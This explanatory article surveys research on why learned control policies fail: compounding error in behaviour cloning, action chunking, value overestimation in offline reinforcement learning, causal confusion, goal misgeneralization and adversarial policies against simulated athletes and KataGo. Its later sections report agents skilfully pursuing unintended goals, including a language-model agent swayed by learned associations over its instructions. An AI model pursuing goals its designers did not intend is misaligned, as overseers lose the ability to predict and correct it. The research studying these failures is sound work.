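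The reason is that a stable system can become unstable when a policy reacts to it in the wrong way, as a driver can make a trailer sway by overcorrecting. The proof uses two systems, A and B, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, x and y. In the relevant part of the recordings, x is always zero, and along y the two systems and their experts behave identically. The learner therefore cannot tell which system it is in. With one choice of the constants, a policy that copies the expert along y changes x at each step by the rule

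x → (1.2 + k)x in system A, and x → (−0.95 + k)x in system B

where k is the policy's own reaction to x. A's expert uses k = −1.2 and B's expert uses k = 0.95, so each brings x to zero at once in its own system. In the other system, the same reaction makes x 2.15 times as large at every step. To stop x from growing, k must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, k = −0.125, multiplies the size of x by 1.075 per step in either system, which turns an error of 0.001 into about 1.4 after 100 steps.

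Both systems are stable when left alone, so a policy that does nothing would be safe, but it would fail to imitate the expert in states the recordings contain. In system A, an increase in x affects y, which then pushes x back down. A policy that copies the expert along y cancels this push. The initial error in x comes from another region of the state space, where the expert's action is hard to learn precisely.

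Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system built this way. During ordinary behaviour cloning, the policies' error on held-out recordings fell, but they performed worse when run on the system. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damps random disturbances.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. A learner that did know could consider only policies that keep the system stable. The theorem also assumes that policies are smooth, use only the current state, and have no state-dependent randomness. Dropping any one of these assumptions can avoid the exponential growth in this construction.

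Randomness can help. Suppose the right correction is either 1.1x or −1.1x, and the policy has no information about which, so it picks one at random with equal probability at every step. Half the time this brings x to zero, where it stays, and otherwise it makes x 2.2 times as large. After ten steps, the chance that x is still not zero is 1 in 1,024, although in that case x is very large. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, can have this kind of state-dependent randomness, and they did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the experiments.

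Varied demonstrations can also limit how errors build up. If the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in all directions, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to the horizon. In the example above, demonstrations with small non-zero values of x would have shown how the expert reacts to x, and so whether the system was A or B.

If the system is unstable when left alone, changing the kind of policy may not be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some such systems, every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can produce a policy whose error when run is at least a constant times 2ᵀ · ε, up to a cap. This holds even if the policy is random, changes abruptly with the state or uses the whole history. An error of one in a million could grow to about 1 within 20 steps. The proof applies only when the state has enough dimensions, about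 30 for a horizon of 20, and in some unstable one-dimensional systems a policy can avoid this growth.

These exponential results are consistent with the earlier bounds. Ross and Bagnell count how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, while Simchowitz and colleagues measure how far it differs. When nearly every action differs slightly, the count is useless, but the distance can still be tiny at first and then grow. The growth also stops at the maximum cost, so the total never exceeds the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy's choices to be nearly indistinguishable from the expert's over a whole run, which a learner cannot achieve in general when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range. Their walker's results did not get worse with length even though its actions were also continuous, which is possible because an exponential lower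 bound for some systems doesn't imply exponential growth in all.

### Why action chunking helps

Nearly all recent large robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before the next observation. The robot can't react to surprises in the meantime, but in a stable system, chunking also stops the policy from reacting wrongly to its own small errors.

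Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that, under suitable conditions, predicting actions in long enough chunks removes the exponential growth when the system is stable by itself. Suppose every new prediction can triple the current deviation, and the system shrinks any deviation by 20% per step. With a new prediction at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 per step. With chunks of ten actions, the factor over a whole chunk is 3 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.32, so the deviation shrinks. They showed that the total error is then at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. The chunks need not be long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

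This proof requires the policy to carry out the sequence it predicts without new observations. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, and that the number of actions carried out mattered more than the number predicted.

Chunking suits robot arms because the policy usually outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them and corrects disturbances on the way. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking worked very badly on it.

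In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking works because the policy makes fewer decisions per task. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried a random delay, in which each step uses a chunked policy's prediction from a randomly chosen earlier observation. The table gives success rates in simulation. Libero and Robomimic are collections of robot-arm tasks.

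| Task | One action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so the number of decisions cannot be the main reason for the improvement there.

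Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old observations can be useful. First, the policy had accumulated less error when it made them, so they are more like the training data. Second, people sometimes pause while demonstrating a task. In one task, the demonstrator reached a drawer handle and waited several steps before pulling. The view doesn't change during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current view can't tell how long it has waited. An observation from before the pause helps it time the pull. Pauses explain only part of chunking's benefit, because chunking also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions as well as an older one did.

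Policies given their whole history usually perform badly, even though they have more information than policies given one old observation. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that whole-history policies need too much data. Another possible reason is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it.

Fixed delays performed much worse than chunking on Tool Hang, but random delays performed almost as well. Lazzati and colleagues suggest this is because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, and therefore works like an ensemble. A fixed delay uses only one of those predictions.

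The success of delayed policies is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Although they emphasize acting without new observations, they proved only that chunks are sufficient in a stable system, which leaves room for other methods. The theorem about smooth imitators does not rule out delayed policies either, since it covers only policies that use the current state. For smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues proved the same upper bound on compounding error for chunked and delayed policies.

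### Learning to recover without questioning the expert during training

Chunking is unreliable when the system is unstable, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. The robot deviates most in the directions where the system magnifies errors most, which is where the policy most needs examples.

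Zhang and colleagues proved that training on a mixture of noisy and ordinary runs keeps the error within a factor proportional to the horizon, if the system and the policies are smooth. This is consistent with the result for unstable systems, which assumes that only the expert's ordinary runs are recorded. On HalfCheetah, the method did about as well as DAgger, even though they collected the data all at once and never ran a partly trained policy. Performance collapsed when they recorded the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. They acknowledge that adding noise to a real robot's actions may be undesirable during a delicate task.

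Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use only existing demonstrations to teach a policy to recover from mistakes. Their method, PARS, alters the recorded joint positions of a robot arm and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The policy predicts 20 steps of movement, but for the altered examples the loss covers only the last ten, so the policy can use the first ten to return to the demonstrated path. For example, if a joint should turn from 30° to 50° and the altered reading is 33°, the policy must learn to turn it by 17° instead of 20°.

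Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. All six predicted sequences of actions, since plain single-action cloning succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. PARS raised the average success rate of every policy by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points. For ACT, a transformer policy, the rate rose from 58.8% to 68.2%. Adding noise to the joint positions but keeping all 20 steps as the target gave only 60.0%. A policy trained on all 20 steps learns to ignore the disturbance, whereas PARS lets the policy correct its position.

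Park and Lee also started the policies from states that had drifted away from the demonstrations. With PARS, the predicted movements of four policies ended closer to the demonstrated positions than they began. The two diffusion policies still moved further away, though much less than without PARS.

The improvement in success rates may be somewhat overstated, because the reported figures use the best PARS settings for each task and come from only 50 test runs per task. The policies also received exact measurements of the scene instead of camera images. PARS alters only the readings of the robot's own body, so it provides no examples of how to recover after the robot has knocked over the object it was reaching for.

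## Why learned value estimates are too high for untried actions

Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions, so it can rarely do much better than the person or program it copies. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed record, without new trials, but it tries to improve on the recorded behaviour by estimating how much reward each action would bring and choosing the action with the highest estimate. The record contains no outcomes for untried actions, and the estimates for those actions are often far too high.

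### How Q-learning works

Most of these methods build on Q-learning, which trains a value function Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

Each entry in the record holds a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

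r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The reward comes from the record, but the second term is the network's own estimate for the best action in the next state. If the reward is 1 and that estimate is 50, the target is 50.5. If 50 is too high, so is the target, and later updates carry the error back to earlier states.

A program can compare every action when there are only a few buttons to press, but not when an action is a set of motor torques. In that case a second network, the policy, learns to output the action with the highest estimated value.

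### Why the maximum is biased upwards

The Q-learning target uses the same estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it. This favours actions whose values are overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*).

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any one estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. Now suppose every reward is 0 and this bias enters every update. If the estimates currently average q, the next target averages 0.99 × (q + 1.54). Starting from 0, the average rises to 1.52, then 3.03, and reaches about 97 after 100 rounds. It settles where

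q = 0.99 × (q + 1.54), which gives q ≈ 152

The true value is still 0.

This example is extreme because it assumes that the ten actions are equally good, that their errors are independent, that new errors of the same size appear at every update, and that the task never ends. If one action were better by 5, the maximum would almost always select it and the bias would nearly vanish. If the network overrated all ten actions equally, taking the maximum would add no further bias. Raising every value by 152 also would not change which action is best, so the harm comes from raising some values more than others.

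The errors don't have to be independent for this bias to occur, though. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the true values are equal, and the errors for m actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this is 1/3, which would still take the estimate to 33 if it were added at every update.

They also found the bias in DQN, a deep Q-learning program that plays Atari video games. Its value estimates were consistently too high in the six games they plotted, and in two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy uses one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it. In the example above, a second network with independent errors would give the chosen action an average value of 0. In their practical version, Double DQN, the second network is an older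 copy of the first, so their errors remain correlated. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions instead, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

### Why a fixed record does not correct the error

An agent that can act during training will eventually try an action it overrates. The reward is lower than predicted, and training on that experience lowers the estimate. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so this correction never happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the risks of online learning to exploration and those of offline learning to extrapolations the agent cannot check.

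*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data. These errors can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions selects the positive ones. During training, the next states in the targets all come from the data, so only the actions are unfamiliar. Once the policy runs, its errors can compound and lead it to unfamiliar states as well.

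Unlike in the example of ten actions, the errors can also grow with the estimates. If the network always values some untried action 5% above its estimate for the recorded one, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395. The estimate never settles, and one that starts at 1 passes five million within 400 updates.

A ReLU network can produce this kind of error by continuing a rising trend beyond the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested this on four simulated tasks by training value functions only on recorded actions, then searching for the action with the highest estimated value. The recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum possible size, while the highest-valued ones averaged 95% to 99%. The training targets did not use a maximum over actions, so extrapolation alone was enough to favour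 extreme actions. Layer normalisation hardly changed the result, because bounded value estimates can still rise up to the edge of the permitted action range.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard method that learns a value function and a policy together. The agents learned from three kinds of data, each taken from a million steps of another DDPG agent's behaviour.

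In the first condition, the other agent had added large random noise to its actions throughout its training, so the data were varied. In the second, two agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one chose the actions. In the third, a fully trained agent supplied expert data.

In all three conditions, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that supplied the data. The researchers measured the true value of its policy by running it and adding up the discounted rewards. The estimated values were unstable or diverged from the true ones. With expert data, the agent soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken and failed to learn the task.

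The second condition is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. Only the acting agent's mistakes led to new data about the actions it overrated, and its value estimates stayed stable. The passive agent did worse in every trial.

Standard methods can still learn offline if the data cover enough of the possible actions. On two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, Fujimoto and colleagues' DDPG agent learned from only 5,000 random steps. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) reported much larger successes on 60 Atari games. Its agents learned from the entire training history of DQN agents, about 50 million steps per dataset, and were not required to stay close to the data.

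The original DQN method, trained offline, beat the fully trained online DQN agent on only 17 games. With a different optimiser it did so on 41, and a method that trains random mixtures of many value estimates did so on 49, so the choice of algorithm matters as well as the data. But when the Atari data came from a single policy, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that standard methods did worse than that policy. Data recorded while an agent learns includes many mistakes and their consequences, which data from a single policy may lack.

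### Staying near the recorded actions

The first remedies restricted which actions the policy could choose. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. BCQ then slightly adjusts each of ten proposals and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

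BCQ matched or beat the agent that supplied the data in every condition, although behaviour cloning did better than BCQ on expert data. BCQ also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, which a pure imitator could not do. However, BCQ cannot choose a good action that is very different from everything in the data, and it depends on the generative model to produce suitable actions.

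Restricting the policy does not necessarily correct the value function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined BEAR, another method that keeps the policy near the data. On recordings of an expert hopper, BEAR's value function gave the best of several random actions higher values than the recorded ones, and the gap widened during training. The policy eventually performed worse.

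### Lowering the values of untried actions

Kumar and colleagues changed the value function itself. Conservative Q-learning minimises

α · E_s[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼data} Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The last term is the usual Q-learning loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty before it. The log of the summed exponentials is close to the largest value, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest value estimates. The term with the minus sign raises the values of recorded actions. If a recorded action has a value of 5 and two untried ones have values of 5 and 9, the penalty is 9.04 − 5 = 4.04, and about 96% of the downward push falls on the action valued at 9.

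They proved that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the policy's predicted value is no higher than its true value. The predicted values of individual actions can still be too high. The proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, so it covers rare actions but not absent ones. The result extends to some simplified neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

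The next table gives the predicted value minus the true value for policies trained on three sets of hopper data. The first two methods train several value functions and use the lowest estimate, a common precaution against overestimation.

| Source of the data | Lowest of 2 | Lowest of 20 | BEAR | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 | −7 |
| Mixture of policies | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −11 |
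| Mediocre and expert policies | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 | −43 |

Even the lowest of 20 estimates was far too high, which suggests that the networks made many of the same errors on untried actions. Fujimoto and colleagues had found a related problem when they trained a policy to choose actions on which several value functions agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy's actions still diverged from the expert's.

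Conservative Q-learning helped most when the data combined good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert hopper data, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method. On expert data alone, it did about as well as behaviour cloning.

Kumar and colleagues also showed that this pessimistic method in effect penalises a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. The penalty is sensible when that behaviour was good, but less so when much of it was random. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data grew.

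### Never asking about untried actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided the problem by computing targets without evaluating any untried action. They replaced the maximum in the target with a separate function V(s), which estimates the value of the better recorded actions in a state. To train V, they weighted the squared error by τ when the recorded action's value was above V(s) and by 1 − τ when it was below.

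If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the best V satisfies τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = 10τ. Setting τ = 0.5 gives the average, 5, while τ = 0.9 gives 9, which is close to the value of the best recorded action. The policy is then trained to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds V.

The method can still combine good parts of different recordings, because V passes information back from later states. In a maze, it can join the first half of one route to the second half of another. But if no recording includes the correct turn at a junction, even in similar states, the method has little basis for choosing it. Setting τ very close to 1 brings V nearer to the value of the best recorded action, but also makes V more sensitive to overestimated values.

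### When extrapolation helps

The main remedies of 2018 to 2021 are still in use. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the common strategies as keeping the policy near the data and lowering the values of unsupported actions. Researchers have recently tried to be more selective about which extrapolation they suppress.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) classified the unfamiliar actions that a policy chose during training as beneficial or harmful. When the data came from mediocre policies, beneficial actions clearly outnumbered harmful ones. When the data also included expert behaviour, the two were about equally common, because the expert's actions were already hard to improve on. These proportions don't describe untried actions in general, since the policy was already learning to avoid harmful ones. Still, they are evidence that penalising every unfamiliar action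 misses chances to improve, especially when the recorded behaviour is poor.

The method in the 2025 study of extreme actions also allows more extrapolation. It trains the value function to give very low values to actions far beyond the robot's physical limits, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This encourages values to decrease as actions move away from the data, without directly penalising any action the robot can perform. The method also scales up the rewards. Combined with layer normalisation, this makes the network distinguish more sharply between recorded and unrecorded actions, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on the values of unrecorded ones.

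Better value estimates may not be enough, however. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended more on how a method turned values into a policy, and on how well that policy worked in new states during deployment. When more data can be collected, it recommends gathering data that cover more of the possible situations.

### Offline training as a starting point for robots

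Robotics researchers now apply these methods to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *VGAS* (2026) adapts such a model from a few examples by using a value function to choose among candidate action sequences, much as BCQ chooses among proposals. *ALOE* (2026) learns values from a mixture of demonstrations, runs by earlier policies and human interventions. It did better than other ways of improving such models on four real tasks (packing smartphones, folding laundry, sorting objects and assembling phones).

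ALOE alternates training with new runs on real robots, so it is not purely offline. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) does the same with a fleet of robots. It starts from data that people collected, then deploys the policy on many tasks and trains it further on the data the robots collect. If the value function overrates an action, this training can correct the estimate, but only after a robot has tried the action and done worse than predicted.

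## Policies that stay skilful and still fail

A policy that drifts off course or picks an action whose value it overestimates usually ends up doing something visibly wrong. Other failures are harder to notice because the policy still acts skilfully. A game character may clear every obstacle but run past its target, and a Go program can outplay professionals yet lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

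### A brake light that predicts braking

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two identical networks trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of a driver. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks imitate the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake only when the light is on. This is causal confusion, since the light accompanies braking but doesn't cause it.

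Held-out recordings would barely reveal the problem. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames out of every 1,000, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on disagrees with the driver in only two frames, the one where braking starts and the one just after it ends, so it is right 99.8% of the time. But when the policy drives, the light depends on the policy's actions. The light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, which keeps the light off in every later frame and means the policy never brakes.

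*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The light reliably indicates a hazard only while a competent driver controls the pedals. This is another case of a policy causing its own distribution shift. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not catch the failure in time, because it begins with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, and the recordings show the same situation just before the driver brakes.

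The dashboard can do harm even though a network could ignore it, because training rewards whatever predicts the recorded action, and a small light is probably easier to learn from than the many ways a pedestrian can look. De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra number made the policy better at predicting the expert's held-out actions but worse at playing the game.

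They also cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. When it drove the car, however, it travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4, though both figures varied a lot).

### Finding the misleading input by experiment

Covering the dashboard works only if someone knows that the light is the problem. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learned a policy for every subset. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, and researchers generally can't tell from the recordings alone which one contains the true causes. The team ran the policies for some subsets and used the total rewards to estimate how much each input helped or hurt, which let them choose a subset without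 trying them all.

On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs brought performance close to that of a policy that had never received the misleading input. The method also identified the right inputs. On two of the three Atari games, it fully offset the harm from the extra number.

In a second version, the expert said what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most. On the control tasks, this version did better than DAgger, a method in which an expert repeatedly says what to do in the states a policy reaches, and it needed far fewer expert answers. To get similar results, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But the expert's answers did not help on the Atari games, where agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the score.

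The method depends on having separate inputs for causes and distractions. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task, performance fell. For images, they first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which also reduced performance somewhat. They had added the misleading cues themselves, so the results don't show how well the method would find an unknown cue in real driving. Running partly wrong policies in real driving to compare their rewards could also be dangerous.

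### A coin at the end of every level

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to follow a misleading cue instead of pursuing the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

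This failure could be missed by looking only at the score. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, only slightly above the 55.50% baseline for touching the coin in passing. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

During training, "reach the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward, so this is another case of underspecification. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the rule that uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising the share reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000, and an agent that only ran right would have missed the reward in many of them.

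Varying the training data helps only if it separates the two rules clearly enough. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner still relied on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

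A developer also has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) partly automates this choice by favouring training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that only runs right would fall far short on a level with the coin somewhere else, so training would include more such levels. The method reduced the failure, but it can work only if the level generator can move the coin.

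The CoinRun agents also had a value function, which had learned a different cue from the one the policy used. Its estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate fell. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the value estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

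### Lost ability and misdirected ability

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference between an agent that has lost its abilities and one that uses them for the wrong purpose. In it, an agent moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

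When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still found its way around the obstacles, but it followed the partner from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

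In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. This can be worse than losing those abilities, because an agent that gets stuck usually earns a reward of about zero, while a capable one can actively seek out bad outcomes. A robot that moves confidently to the wrong place is also harder to notice than one that gets stuck.

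Langosco and colleagues proposed a mathematical test for telling the two apart. It compares two explanations of an agent's path on a grid. According to one, the agent is heading for some square, and according to the other, it follows a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly ahead. If τ is the path, the agent counts as goal-directed when, on average,

p(τ | heading for some square) > p(τ | fixed rule)

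The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths to imitate each kind of failure rather than taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

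Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour, so an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal or has a desire to reach it. This definition avoids an objection to the word "goal", which suggests that the network represents something it wants and works out how to get it. These experiments don't show that, and an agent that runs right could have learned only a correlation between what is on the screen and which button to press.

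The drawback of this definition is that many goals can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall, and only making the wall passable ruled that out. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. One could call this a goal of reaching yellow things or simply a response to the colour yellow.

The word "goal" is more useful if it helps predict what an agent will do in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. Some agents trained first on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of the objects had shapes or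 a colour that no agent had trained on.

To test whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

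So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this. But this doesn't settle the objection, because the agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training object, especially its shape, and adding up a value for each feature would also produce a consistent ranking. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Training an agent on the right object may therefore not remove a wrong preference it already has.

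Telling a language-model agent its goal in words may not fully solve the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in simple grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, but an object that looked like a goal and had no use in the task still affected its behaviour. The researchers suspect that the instructions did not fully override associations the agent had learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

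### Opponents that exploit a policy's weaknesses

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the environment. An opponent can instead search for the situations in which a policy does worst. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated sports between humanoid robots. The victims had learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of the players. The researchers kept each victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had trained.

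In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner failed because of what it observed of the blocker's body. When the researchers replaced those observations with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. But it did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time. As with the brake light, information that is useful in ordinary conditions made the policy vulnerable when conditions changed.

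The adversary's movements produced unusual activity inside the runner's network, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all also behaved unlike anything in training, yet they won less than 1% of games. The adversary had found particular positions that made the runner act badly. It was less successful when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies, perhaps because it then controlled fewer of the victim's inputs.

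### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were not especially skilful, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

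The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and adding a simple rule stopped it. The second was much harder to stop. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the group. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

It won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo but was not a practical defence.

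For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win. It often changed its estimate only one move before losing the group. The adversary was a weak player that lost to human amateurs.

People could also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack to beat several more strong programs. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

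### How far retraining helped

In the simulated sports, retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. It used a cruder method, tripping the runner, which gave some hope that repeated retraining would eventually remove the subtler weaknesses.

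In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that hope on three defences in Go. First, KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that arise in the attack. Second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. Third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table gives the win rates of newly trained attacks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work.

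| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
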